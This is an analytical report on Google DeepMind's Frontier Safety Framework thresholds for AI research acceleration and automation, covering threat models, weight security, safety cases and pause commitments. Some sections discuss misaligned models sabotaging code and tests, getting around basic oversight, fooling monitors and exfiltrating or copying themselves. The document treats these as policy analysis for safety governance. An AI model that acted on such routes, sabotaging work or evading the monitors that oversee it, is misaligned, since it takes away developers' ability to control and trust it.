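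|---|---|---|---|
| Labour only, no AI tools (1.0) | $5M | $4M | 80% |
| Labour and AI tools (2.0) | $2.75M | $4M | 145% |
| All costs, no AI tools (3.0 and 3.1) | $25M | $24M | 96% |
| All costs, with AI tools; the same experiments support twice the work (3.0 and 3.1) | $12.75M | $24M | 188% |
| All costs, with AI tools; twice the work needs twice the experiments (3.0 and 3.1) | $22.75M | $24M | 105% |

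At 96% of the cost, the AI system is comparable by any standard. The ratio is close to one mostly because both totals include the same large cost for experiments. Even if the AI system cost $10 million, twice as much as the $5 million of labour it replaced, the total would be $30 million against $25 million, only a fifth more. The word "all-inclusive" therefore makes the test much easier for an expensive system to pass when experiments make up most of the budget.

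If the people have AI tools, the answer depends on how they do twice the work. If they choose better experiments and get twice as much from the same $20 million, the AI system costs nearly double. If they run twice as many experiments, for $40 million, the AI system costs only 5% more. Google has not specified which comparison to use. The last two rows could also apply to version 2.0, since a "competitive cost" might or might not include experiments.

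Version 3.1 does not define "all-inclusive costs" either. They might include a share of the cost of training the model. If Google spent $1 billion on training and spread it over 100 teams, each AI team would cost another $10 million in the first year, and the ratio in the third row would rise from 96% to 136%. The costs might also include the time people spend checking the AI's work. Google could price its chips at what it pays for them or at what it charges customers, and the two may be very different.

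The test also doesn't account for speed. An AI system that does a team's yearly work in a week for $24 million gets the same result on the test as one that takes the full year for the same price, though the faster system could transform a laboratory. And since the price of running a model tends to fall, a model could cross the level without becoming more capable. If it cost $45 million to do $5 million worth of labour, and that price fell threefold each year, it would cost $5 million two years later. A government that had stolen the weights might be willing to pay nine times the cost of human researchers even before the price fell, particularly if it had few researchers of its own.

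On price alone, Google has probably made the level easier to reach since 2024. If "a fraction" meant a fifth, the AI system in the example could have cost at most $1 million under version 1.0, but could now cost about $5 million when compared with an unaided team. The change is cautious, because a model reaches the level sooner. Very good AI tools could reverse it. If the team's tools let it do ten times the work, its labour and tools would cost only $0.55 million for the same amount of work, and an AI system that had to match that price would face a stricter test than under version 1.0.

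### What "hyperbolic growth" means

Version 1.0 combined the low price with a prediction that full automation could enable "hyperbolic growth in AI capabilities". Google DeepMind did not explain the phrase and has not repeated the prediction. The usual argument for such growth is that if an AI researcher costs a tenth as much as a human one, the same salary budget buys ten times as much research labour. Every improvement in AI then also improves the AI researchers, which make the next improvement faster.

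To put this in mathematical form, let *A* be the capability of AI on some scale where doubling has a meaning. A fixed staff of human researchers might improve it by a steady percentage each year:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*

This is exponential growth, which always takes the same time to double. If AI does the research instead, the amount of research effort grows in proportion to *A*. The constant *k* then becomes *cA*, and the equation becomes

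d*A*/d*t* = *cA*²

Dividing by *A*² and integrating gives 1/*A*₀ − 1/*A* = *ct*, where *A*₀ is the capability at the start. Rearranged, the solution is

*A*(*t*) = *A*₀ / (1 − *cA*₀*t*)

If *cA*₀ = 0.5 a year, the denominator is 0.5 after one year, so capability has doubled. The next doubling takes six months, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. All these doublings fit into two years, when the denominator reaches zero and the formula gives an infinite capability. The table compares this curve with exponential growth that starts at the same rate, with *A*₀ set to 1.

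| Years from the start | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic growth | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| Exponential growth | 1 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

After a year the two curves differ by only about a fifth, a gap that a noisy measure of capability could easily hide. Nine months later the hyperbolic one is more than three times as high. A company that waited for clear evidence of hyperbolic growth would have little time left to act.

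Capability can't actually become infinite, so the equation must fail before the two years are up. Limited computing power is one likely reason, because AI researchers also need it to run experiments. If the available chips can support only four times the original research effort, the curve reaches that limit after 18 months. From then on, better AI adds no further effort, and capability grows exponentially at 4 × 0.5 = 2 a year, four times the initial rate, doubling roughly every four months. At the two-year mark, it is about 11 times its starting value. OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink.

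Human work that AI can't take over has the same effect, because it limits the speed of every project. This is a good reason for the word "fully" in the definition, since growth can stay hyperbolic only if no step in the loop runs at human speed. It also counts against the one-team reading, because a laboratory that had automated only its easiest team would still be limited by the speed of the other 19.

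Diminishing returns are another way for the equation to fail. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) notes that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress. The easy discoveries may come first, so that each gain makes the next one harder. One simple way to include this, with *A*₀ still at 1, is to divide the right-hand side by *A* to some power *b*:

d*A*/d*t* = *cA*^(2−*b*)

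With *b* = 0.5, capability still goes to infinity, but in four years instead of two. With *b* = 1, the extra difficulty exactly cancels the extra research effort, and growth is exponential. With *b* = 1.5, growth is slower than exponential, and capability takes four years to reach four times its starting value. Diminishing returns therefore prevent a runaway only if they are strong enough. Google DeepMind did not estimate their strength in version 1.0.

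Google lost little by removing the reference to hyperbolic growth in version 2.0, because the word "potentially" had made such growth a possible result of reaching the level, not a condition for it. The current rationale refers to much more powerful abilities "in a short amount of time", which also covers exponential growth. That is sensible, because even exponential growth would be alarming if the doubling time were four months.

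### Jobs as thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic also have thresholds based on the jobs that AI can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) refers to "fully automated AI R&D" at its "Critical" level, but the job-based half of the definition describes a single role, a superhuman research scientist. OpenAI thus requires more skill than Google, whose threshold only requires a model to do the work of Google's teams, but OpenAI doesn't explicitly require the same breadth. Its definition also has no cost test, so a system that cost a hundred times as much as a human scientist could still qualify. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, an online post, objects that the research-scientist test comes too late because a model must already be better than the best people to meet it. The post proposes halting development when METR's time horizon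 passes two months. OpenAI's lower "High" level describes AI that helps staff rather than replacing them, and Google has no job-based threshold that low. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework.

In March 2025, Anthropic adopted a threshold for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research work. By February 2026, Anthropic (2026) had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, it published a complete rewrite of the policy. Under the July 2026 version, Anthropic's models cross the threshold if they can replace its "entire set" of research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The threshold also applies if AI has dramatically accelerated progress, so one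 job that resists automation can't keep Anthropic below it indefinitely. "Entire set" rules out the one-team reading, and the factor of five would settle the invented case above. The AI system passes in every row of the table, since even in the worst one it costs less than twice as much as the people. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the people have AI tools or whether experiments count, but those questions would seldom change the result with so wide a margin. Google could remove most of the ambiguity in its own level by writing "every team" and giving a cost ratio.

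## The dangers behind the levels, and where each version places them

Google's first version, from 2024, was mainly about malicious outsiders getting hold of a model that is good at AI research. By 2026, the company was also considering what such a model might do by itself and whether society could keep up with the pace of progress.

### Research ability as a misuse risk

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* places both levels in a domain about "the misuse of models capable of accelerating the rate of AI progress". For the acceleration level, Google DeepMind feared that a malicious group would use the model to build a more dangerous one. The extra danger would arise if AI models by then had abilities like those in the other critical levels. If the best AI of the day were little help with weapons or cyberattacks, a group that caught up with it would gain little that was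 dangerous.

The automation level did not have that condition. Anyone with enough computing power could use such a model to go beyond the other critical levels, whatever the best existing models could do. The model could therefore help malicious groups pass the frontier, whereas the lower level was about helping them reach it.

Version 1.0 left the danger of models acting against people to future work. In the post introducing it, Google DeepMind (2024) described the Framework as a complement to its alignment research on training models to act in line with human values.

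Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) still lists AI research under misuse, which it defines as threat actors using a released or stolen model to cause harm. It also says that progress might reach "potentially destabilizing levels" and that research abilities might eventually worsen the risks in other domains. But it has no category for dangers that start with the developer, so its categories don't cover the runaway escalation that the 2024 post had warned about if it starts with Google's own researchers and involves no threat actor.

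Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) moved the research levels into their own section and added two reasons for concern alongside misuse.

The first is that research ability may indicate "a heightened ability to undermine human control of models". A model that can improve training code and run experiments has a good deal of information about how developers train, test and monitor AI. If it had aims of its own, it could use that information to choose where to interfere, and its work might give it the access to do so. Research skill is only evidence that a model could do this and doesn't show whether it would.

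The second danger is that the better models are at research, the more caution slows developers down, which may encourage them to use the models more and accept higher risk. For example, a model might save every researcher at a laboratory a day a week if it could start training runs without asking. Requiring approval for each run would then delay the laboratory's research, and its rivals may have stopped requiring approval.

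Version 2.0 justified the automation level by warning that "an actor" with enough computing power might use the model to reach much greater abilities. Version 3.0 changed the phrase to "an actor (or AI systems)". Its next sentence still refers to AI "wielded by threat actors", so the earlier concern about people misusing AI remained.

### Four threat models

Two months later, in its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind named four main threat models, or accounts of how harm could occur. It did not match them to the two levels, so the last column below is inferred from its description of each one.

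| Threat model | What goes wrong | Likely driver |
|---|---|---|
| Proliferation and misuse | Malicious actors find it easier to develop dangerous AI | Both, but automation more strongly |
| Systemic dependence on untrusted systems | Developers rely on a capable assistant that subtly subverts their work | Automation, even if partial |
| Geopolitical and economic destabilization | Some countries or companies automate research far more than others | Automation, with acceleration widening the gap |
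| Rapid progress outpacing institutional adaptation | Human oversight and governance can't respond in time | Acceleration |

A hostile group that wants to build advanced AI needs both researchers and chips. A model that doubles the pace of a ten-person team helps, but the group still needs the team. If the model can do all the research, the group no longer needs the team, and chips become the main obstacle. This may be why Google mentions "adequate computational resources" in its reasons for the automation level but not in those for the acceleration level.

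Dependence on untrusted systems can grow even if research doesn't accelerate. If a company used AI to halve its research staff and progressed no faster than before, fewer people would be there to notice that the AI had weakened a safety test or left a flaw in its successor. The danger could also begin long before full automation. If people read only a tenth of the code that AI writes, a saboteur could hide flaws in the rest, even if people still make every important decision. The danger depends on how much of the work goes unchecked, which neither level measures.

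Google attributes the third threat to "disparities in ML R&D automation", but speed also makes these disparities worse. Suppose one country is a year ahead of another and its research runs twice as fast. Over the next two years, it makes four years' worth of progress at its rival's pace while the rival makes two, so its lead grows from one year to three. This can happen without any theft or misbehavior by a model. Testing a single model can't reveal the danger, because it depends on what everyone else has. Addressing the first threat also conflicts with addressing this one, because strong security keeps a model away from malicious groups but preserves its owner's advantage.

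The fourth threat comes from the speed of AI progress. If a regulator needs 18 months to write a rule and a new generation of AI arrives every 12 months, AI advances one and a half generations before the rule is finished. At twice the pace, it advances three. Automation adds to this threat only if it speeds up progress. A model that did all the researchers' work at their old speed and cost would reach the automation level, but it wouldn't put the regulator any further behind.

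Google DeepMind noted that most of these threat models involve "well-resourced threat actors". The first clearly does, and so does the third if hostile governments count. The second and fourth, as the company describes them, could happen even if everyone involved meant well.

### Why there are two levels but no estimate of harm

Google says it has two levels because acceleration and automation would probably appear together, but either could increase some of the risks by itself. For example, a laboratory could double its pace with people checking everything, which would strain institutions without much dependence on AI. Or it could replace its staff and go no faster, which would make it depend heavily on AI without putting much strain on institutions. A single level based on only one of these abilities could miss one of these cases.

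The official names now reflect this reasoning better. In version 1.0 the two thresholds were levels 1 and 2 of the same scale, as if automation were just more acceleration. Since version 2.0 each has been level 1 of its own scale, which also leaves room for a second acceleration level.

Google DeepMind did not try to model how much harm would follow from either ability, explaining that the scenarios were abstract, uncertain and new, with no historical data. It said it had instead set the levels where its research indicated "in a holistic sense" that a model needed stronger safeguards.

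The first threat alone illustrates the difficulty. It can be divided into five steps: a group steals the model, finds enough computing power, builds a better model, gets a dangerous ability from it, and uses that ability. If experts put the chance of each step, given the ones before, between 10% and 50%, the chance of the whole sequence is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 32. Such a wide range would be little help in setting a threshold.

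But Google DeepMind did make estimates elsewhere in the same report, despite a lack of data. It called its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons "highly uncertain" for much the same reason, but still found them useful for deciding which scenarios mattered most. It also studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years and divided each into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective. One or two specialists per case estimated what each phase had cost, and Google DeepMind estimated how much of it AI could foreseeably automate.

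Google could do something similar for AI research, which also has phases and budgets. It knows what its own projects cost, so it could estimate how much time and money a stolen model would save a group with a given number of chips. The estimate wouldn't cover what the group did next, which is the hardest part to predict, but it would give some idea of how dangerous a given acceleration is.

The definitions have the same gap. Since version 3.0, all three critical levels for misuse have required "additional expected harm at severe scale". If Google concluded that a model's help with weapons would add very little harm, the model would be below the relevant level. The research levels don't mention harm, so a model could reach one even if Google thought harm was unlikely. This is cautious, but it leaves Google with no published argument for where "substantially" should begin.

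### The removed Autonomy domain

Version 1.0 also had a domain called Autonomy, with one critical level. A model would reach that level if it could acquire resources by itself and use them to run and sustain more copies of itself on rented hardware. For example, it might earn money from freelance programming, rent a server and install a copy, which would then do the same. If every copy could pay for one more each month, there would be 4,096 after a year.

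Google DeepMind worried that a shortage of resources would not hold such a model back, and that it would be especially hard to constrain if "well-equipped bad actors" supported it. Google DeepMind classed this scenario as misuse, like everything else in version 1.0, even though it sounds like an AI that has escaped human control.

Google DeepMind removed the domain in version 2.0. It explained in a footnote that its new section on misalignment covered most of the "advanced risk", and that its threat models for misuse suggested such a model would need no extra deployment safeguards and only a modest level of security.

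The new section, however, covered a different ability. Its two levels were for instrumental reasoning, which broadly means working out what steps would serve a goal. A model would reach the first level if it had enough situational awareness and stealth that, without extra safeguards, Google could not rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Situational awareness here means finding and using relevant facts about its own deployment, and stealth means getting around basic oversight. The second level applied if Google still could not rule this out while monitoring the model's outputs, including its written reasoning.

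Surviving independently and acting by stealth are separate abilities. A model could earn money and rent servers openly, while one that can hide changes to a company's code might not survive a day outside the company's computers. Google has had no threshold for self-copying since version 1.0. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 come closest, as they include a remark that security measures also protect against a model "exfiltrating itself", or copying its own weights out of the company.

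Anyone reading about Google's "autonomy" threshold needs to check which version the writer means, because Google has used the word for different dangers. In version 1.0, "Autonomy level 1" is about a model that sustains copies of itself. Version 2.0 dropped the Autonomy domain but named its automation level "Machine Learning R&D autonomy level 1", which is about a model that does AI research without people. This is a separate threshold and did not replace the earlier one. Both versions also had a "Cyber autonomy level 1", for automated attacks on poorly defended organisations. Version 3.0 changed the research name to "automation" and dropped the cyber one.

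### The tiers in version 3.1

| Version | AI research | Models that undermine human control | Self-copying models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Misuse | Left to future work | Autonomy level 1, as misuse |
| 2.0 | Misuse | Two instrumental reasoning levels, under "Deceptive Alignment" | No level |
| 3.0 | Its own section | The same two levels, under "Misalignment", "illustrative only" | No level |
| 3.1 | Joint section with misalignment | One tracked level, with the research levels above it | No level |

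Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) arranges the joint section in tiers. The lowest is the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, where misalignment risks "may begin to arise". The two research levels are above it, and there "misalignment, misuse and structural risks" may become severe. The glossary does not define structural risks, but the term usually refers to harm that comes from competition or the pace of change and has no single culprit, which would cover the third and fourth threat models. Google also deleted version 3.0's sentence about the pressure to deploy models more riskily, and that danger presumably now counts as structural too.

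The tracked level has almost the same wording as the old first level of instrumental reasoning. Google lowered the harm associated with it from severe to significant, but attached more requirements to it. In version 3.0, the misalignment levels were only illustrations, with no rules for deciding whether the risk was acceptable. In version 3.1, Google adds such rules and commits to periodic risk assessments once a model reaches the tracked level.

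The Framework no longer includes the second instrumental reasoning level, so it has no named point at which monitoring a model's reasoning stops being enough. Google might still notice if monitoring became inadequate, since its assessments consider how well the safeguards work.

There is a good argument for calling the lower tier less than severe. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind drew on earlier research to argue that a misaligned model would need basic situational awareness and "top human-level stealth" to cause severe harm, which it expected to come from sabotaging code, research or decisions. The tracked level requires only enough stealth to get around basic oversight, so a model could reach it and still not be stealthy enough for serious sabotage. But the same argument suggests that the critical level should require a model to be as stealthy as the best people, whereas version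 3.1 defines that level by research ability.

The tiers therefore track different abilities rather than steps on one scale. A model could become very good at research while remaining bad at hiding its actions, or it could reach the stealth level while nowhere near automating research. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the outside analysis, makes the related point that a tracked level, unlike an alert threshold, marks a risk in its own right.

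The analysis also criticizes Google for not saying which tests would show that a model had reached the tracked level. The phrase "cannot rule out" adds to the problem because it makes a model's classification depend partly on how much Google knows. Better tests could put a model below the level, or a new doubt could put it above, even if the model had not changed.

### Whether the merger makes the danger clearer

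Google has not explained why it merged the two domains. According to the outside analysis, it was presumably because they have similar threat models and need similar safeguards, which is plausible. A developer that lets a misaligned model do its research gives it an excellent opportunity for sabotage, since the model may write the code that trains its successor and the tests meant to catch its faults. Even before the merger, Google DeepMind called the research levels a "more mature" way of managing misalignment risk than its tests of stealth. The misalignment section of version 3.0 did not include this point, so the merger made the Framework easier to follow.

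Still, research ability is an imperfect measure of a model's ability to do harm unnoticed. A model that doubled the pace of AI progress would reach the acceleration level even if sabotage were a minor concern because the model was bad at hiding its actions and people checked its work line by line. A model that maintained the software for Google's data centres and hid its changes well, but had done nothing to speed up AI research, would reach only the tracked level, which is for harm that is "significant but not severe". Yet Google thinks a misaligned model could cause severe harm by sabotaging code, among other ways.

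The glossary in version 3.1 adds to the mismatch by defining the joint domain partly by "misaligned propensities", or what a model tends to do. But the domain's three thresholds all concern what a model can do or what its use has achieved, so a model can cross all of them without being misaligned. Google considers propensities later, when it judges how much risk remains. This order makes sense because a model's tendencies are hard to measure and a misaligned model might hide them.

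A single threshold also covers dangers that need different remedies. If Google announced that a model had reached the acceleration level, governments would learn that they had less time to respond, but not how much of the model's work people were checking or how far other countries had fallen behind. Better security would make theft less likely but would not address unchecked work, and neither security nor checking would narrow a gap between countries.

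The merger therefore makes the link between research and misalignment clearer, but it also makes it harder to tell which danger a given threshold stands for. Google DeepMind could keep the joint section and fix much of this problem by adding a critical level for advanced stealth and stating which threat models each research level is meant to cover. Its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon partly separates the dangers again, with one assessment for the risks of AI research and another for loss of control. Both come under the heading "Loss of Control", which fits the first of the four threat models poorly, since a hostile group that used a stolen model to build weapons might have full control of it.

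## What Google says it will do when a level is reached

For each of these dangers, Google's two main responses are to guard the model's weights more closely and to review the safeguards on its use. In version 1.0, Google also promised to stop work until the protections were ready. It weakened that promise in version 2.0 and removed it in version 3.0.

### Security for the weights

In version 1.0, Google DeepMind described five security levels, numbered 0 to 4, and four levels of deployment safeguards, numbered 0 to 3. At security level 0 it would use ordinary industry controls, such as multi-factor authentication. At security level 4 people would generally have no access to the weights. But Google didn't say which level a model would need at any of its thresholds, and left that to future work.

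In version 2.0, Google DeepMind filled the gap and switched to a security scale from RAND, an American research organisation. It recommended RAND security level 3 for the acceleration level and level 4 for the automation level, and has kept both recommendations since. The switch makes version 1.0 easy to misread, because its security level 3 was roughly RAND's level 4. Its top level was roughly RAND's level 5, which Google has never recommended for any threshold.

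In the RAND report, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined each level by the attackers that a developer could probably keep out. They identified 38 distinct ways to attack and estimated which kinds of attacker could manage each one, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The sizes in the table are rough upper limits for a single operation.

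| RAND level | Attackers the developer can probably stop | Size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups, in their ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

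The main difference between Google's two recommendations is whether a foreign intelligence service could steal the model. At level 3, a criminal gang or a disgruntled employee should be unable to steal it, but a state that assigned 100 people to the theft for a year might well succeed. At level 4, that state should fail too, unless it made the theft a top national priority. A state might give that priority to stealing a model that could do all of AI researchers' work, so even level 4 could be too low.

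Google has adopted RAND's goals but not its lists of concrete measures. In footnotes to version 3.0, Google DeepMind wrote that level 3 "may include" measures to stop any one person from accessing the weights alone and to keep data from leaving. Level 4 may add isolated weights and better-protected data centres. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, noted in a comparison of company policies that Google does not specify the measures for each level. Google explains that security is an active research area and that it expects the measures to change a lot. That is a fair reason not to fix every detail, but outsiders can't check whether Google has reached level 3 without knowing what it includes.

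Version 3.0 also has a new argument against going beyond security level 3 for the acceleration level. Google expects acceleration to come from systems of models and workflows, so it thinks the weights matter less by themselves, and it treats this as a reason against security that would substantially slow innovation. Suppose a model and its tools double the pace of Google's research, but a thief with only the weights and some public tools gets a 30% speed-up. Stealing the weights would then be worth much less than you would expect from the doubling.

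The thief could also steal the tools, or use the model to help rebuild them. If the workflows matter more than the weights, Google has more reason to protect the workflows, and that may be harder. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that methods and design know-how are spread across source code, documents, experimental systems and people, and that a brief conversation can pass some of them on. It proposes a separate set of five security levels for this knowledge. Google's ordinary corporate security presumably covers its research tools to some extent, but the Framework recommends a security level only for weights. The argument therefore supports protecting the weights less without adding any protection for the workflows.

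In version 3.1, Google DeepMind raised its recommended security level for the weapons, cyberattack and manipulation thresholds from 2 to "2+", and left the research thresholds at 3 and 4. Level 2+ adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, with measures such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response. RAND's level 3 covers much the same attackers, so the security recommended for the acceleration threshold is no longer much stricter than for the misuse thresholds. Level 3 still differs mainly in its measures, such as preventing any one person from accessing the model weights alone.

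### From public release to internal use

Google relies on a safety case to address what it and its customers do with a model they are allowed to use, which security does not cover. A safety case is a structured argument that the model's risks have been reduced to an acceptable level. Under version 3.1, staff first develop safeguards, such as limiting what the model can access, monitoring its actions and auditing its work. They then test whether outsiders, or the model itself, could get around these safeguards. They also consider how the model tends to behave, what related incidents have happened and how much its abilities might still improve. A governance body inside the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

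*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes three possible arguments for a safety case: the model is unable to do the harm, the safeguards would stop it, or the model is unlikely to try. A model that has reached a research level has the ability a thief would want, so Google can't use the first argument for theft. It might still be able to use it for sabotage, if the model is bad at hiding what it does. Otherwise Google has to rely on its safeguards or on the model's good behaviour.

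For example, suppose Google wants a model to edit its training code, and a monitor catches 95% of the harmful edits that testers plant. If sabotage takes three harmful edits and the monitor's mistakes are independent, all three get through once in 8,000 attempts. If a trick that fools the monitor once fools it every time, all three get through once in 20 attempts. Staff would need evidence about which case is closer to the truth, and reviewers would need to know how much risk is too much, but Google has not published a figure for that.

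Google has changed which uses need this review. Version 2.0 required it only for "general availability", meaning public release for production use without significant restrictions. Google could therefore have used a model at the automation level throughout its own research without a review. Version 1.0 came closer to covering internal use, because two of its deployment levels included monitoring or restrictions on it. Google dropped those measures when it turned one of the levels into the general procedure in version 2.0.

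Version 3.0 extended the review to all external deployments and to "large scale" internal ones. Version 3.1 replaced "large scale" with "high-risk", which the glossary defines as use by employees that could enable severe threat scenarios. The glossary's two examples are building internal security infrastructure and automating ML R&D.

The rule now depends on what a model is used for instead of how many people use it. A model that 10,000 employees use to draft emails is a large deployment but probably not a high-risk one. Version 3.1 also covers small but very risky deployments that version 3.0 would probably have missed, such as five engineers letting a model rewrite the software that controls access to Google's weights. But Google decides what counts as high-risk, and it's not clear how much help with research counts as "automating" it. A model could double the pace of AI progress as an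 assistant while people made every decision. If Google didn't call that automation, the model might reach the acceleration level without its main use ever needing a review.

Internal use matters more for the research levels than for any others. A model that is good at designing weapons is dangerous mainly if outsiders use it, and Google requires no safety case for its own employees to use one. But Google has the chips, data and staff to do much more with a model that is good at AI research than a customer with a few rented chips could. Even if Google never released it, the model could speed up AI progress, put hidden flaws in its successor or widen Google's lead over everyone else.

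The review may come too late. A safety case must come before high-risk internal use, but a model reaches the acceleration level only through actual use, most likely Google's own. The first model to reach it will therefore already have had months of such use. Google could still review the model before giving it more work, or start the review early if a model seems close to the level.

The automation level depends on what a model can do, so Google could in principle test for it before using the model. However, version 3.1 requires a formal assessment of a new model's critical abilities only before its first external release. Google says it runs its risk process "as appropriate" throughout development, which allows an earlier assessment but doesn't require one before internal use. The tracked level for stealth is a partial safeguard, because a model that reaches it needs a risk assessment before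 high-risk internal use even if it is below both research levels.

### Putting work on hold

In version 1.0, Google said it "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or adopt additional protocols such as more precise tests, if a model set off Google's early warnings before the right protections were ready. Google could therefore continue without pausing if it adopted those protocols. Either way, it aimed to ensure that no model reached a critical level without appropriate security, and that it deployed no such model without appropriate safeguards.

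Under version 2.0, the response plan "may involve" putting deployment or development on hold if the available protections might not be enough. Google could therefore follow the policy without ever pausing. By then, Google had also dropped the aim of keeping models below a critical level until their security was ready. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 do not mention putting work on hold.

Both of these versions still bar a model at a research level from external use, and from the kinds of internal use that need a review, until the governance body accepts its safety case. Without that acceptance, those uses are in effect paused. But poor deployment safeguards don't stop Google from developing the model further. The table sets out the conditions in version 3.1.

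| Google's next step with the model | Safeguards needed at a research level? | Safeguards needed at a misuse level? | Adequate security needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train it further | No | No | Yes |
| Ordinary internal use | No | No | Yes |
| High-risk internal use | Yes | No | Yes |
| External release | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If reviewers found that a model at the automation level kept sabotaging its monitors, Google would have to keep it away from high-risk work but could continue training it. More training may be how Google fixes the fault, which is a good reason to allow it. But the rule also lets Google train the model to be more capable while the fault remains.

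Inadequate security is more serious for Google, because the security condition covers development as well as use. Read strictly, it means Google could not call it acceptable to keep developing a poorly protected model at either level. The text doesn't say what Google would do instead, but the obvious answer is to stop developing the model. The condition was looser in version 3.0, which introduced the whole list of conditions with "for example" and so left room to accept a model on other grounds. Google deleted those words in version 3.1, the newest version.

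In version 3.1, Google also wrote that it may choose specific protections only when a model reaches a level, because it can't always anticipate the right ones for models beyond the current frontier. That makes a pause more likely to be necessary. If, for example, isolating the weights takes six months and Google starts on the day a model reaches the automation level, it must either pause for six months or work with a model that lacks the recommended protection.

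A pause is also the only one of these responses that would directly slow AI progress. In version 2.0, Google wrote that the research levels might need measures beyond security and deployment safeguards, so that safety work and social institutions could keep up, and that it was researching what those might be. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 don't include any such measures. The closest they come is an aim to share information with governments if a model at a critical level poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety".

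### The exceptions

Google can accept a model at either research level without the recommended security if it judges the existing security adequate, for instance because that security matches what other developers apply to similar models. It can also do so if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

Google's condition for adjusting its recommendations based on other models has become easier to meet. In version 2.0, Google said it might do so if a model was much like widely available ones that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". Since version 3.0, it has been enough for similar public models to have weaker security. Stelling and colleagues warn that one company lowering such a standard also lowers the baseline for the others. Suppose three companies have similar models, two with level 3 security and one with level 2. The first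 two could cite the third to call level 2 adequate, although nobody had shown that it was safe.

The exception for open release is hard to reconcile with the automation level, since Google says unrestricted access to a model at that level could be catastrophic. An open release is also an external deployment, so it would still need a safety case. That case would be difficult to make because, as Google points out, anyone with the weights may be able to remove the safeguards. The exception is more likely to matter for the acceleration level, perhaps once many developers have models that are just as useful for research.

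Google recommends level 4 security for the automation level but emphasises that the frontier AI field "as a whole" must adopt it. It doesn't say what it would do if other companies refused. In version 2.0, Google wrote that its own adoption of the Framework's protocols "may depend" on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in version 3.0 but still says that its security recommendations have limited value to society unless the entire field follows them.

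Google's argument has some merit, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a company with an automation-level model has a 20% chance of having it stolen in a given year with weak security and a 2% chance with strong security, and that thefts from different companies are independent. The table gives the chance that thieves get at least one such model.

| Companies with such a model | All have weak security | Only Google has strong security | All have strong security |
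|---|---|---|---|
| Google alone | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| Two | 36% | 22% | 4% |
| Five | 67% | 60% | 10% |

With five companies, Google's security effort alone lowers the chance of a theft from 67% to 60%, possibly at great cost to its research. If all five make the effort, the chance falls to 10%. This is a good argument for common rules, but a weaker one for waiting until other companies act. If Google were the first to reach the automation level, there would be no less careful rival to steal from, and the chance of a theft would depend on Google's own security. The argument for waiting is therefore weakest when the level first matters. Waiting would also give the other companies a reason to delay.

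Stelling and colleagues make the related criticism that version 3.0 lets Google justify deploying a model by comparing its added risk with that of competitors' models. This applies less to the research levels. Google lists other public models among the factors to consider for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, but leaves them out of the list for AI research in both version 3.0 and version 3.1. The lists are only examples, but the comparison with rivals that Google states for the research levels is about security, not safeguards on use.

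The exact wording may matter legally. Stelling and colleagues note that a California law, SB-53, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework, though what counts as a violation is still unclear. A developer can hardly violate a sentence that says it "may" pause. The law makes firm promises more valuable to the public but gives companies a reason to make fewer of them.

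### How outsiders rated the commitments

Stelling and colleagues, working at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the published frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored optional commitments lower than firm ones. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two more checked it for consistency. Version 3.0 of Google's framework came fifth with an overall score of 20%, compared with a median of 18%.

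| Subject | Google | Highest of the twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 20% | 34% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards and monitoring) | 27% | 41% |
| Security goals for each threshold | 63% | 63% |
| Concrete security measures | 25% | 74% |
| Policy on pausing development | 10% | 50% |
| Risk governance | 12% | 49% |

Google did better than anyone else at stating how secure its models should be, but much worse at explaining how it would secure them. The reviewers found no clear commitment from Google to pause development. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI shared the top score of 50% on pausing, but Anthropic's score is now out of date because it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally in February 2026. Anthropic published its reasons at length, whereas Google did not explain the missing sentence in version 3.0 of its framework.

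The governance score is partly due to another deletion. Version 2.0 named three internal councils that might approve a response plan, while version 3.0 refers only to the "appropriate governance function". Google added a governance section in version 3.1, but that section doesn't name a council either.

These scores rate companies' written commitments, so Google might protect its models very well and still score badly because it has published few details. The standard is also demanding, since a company that matched the highest score any company got on each criterion would get only 54%. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third with 24%.

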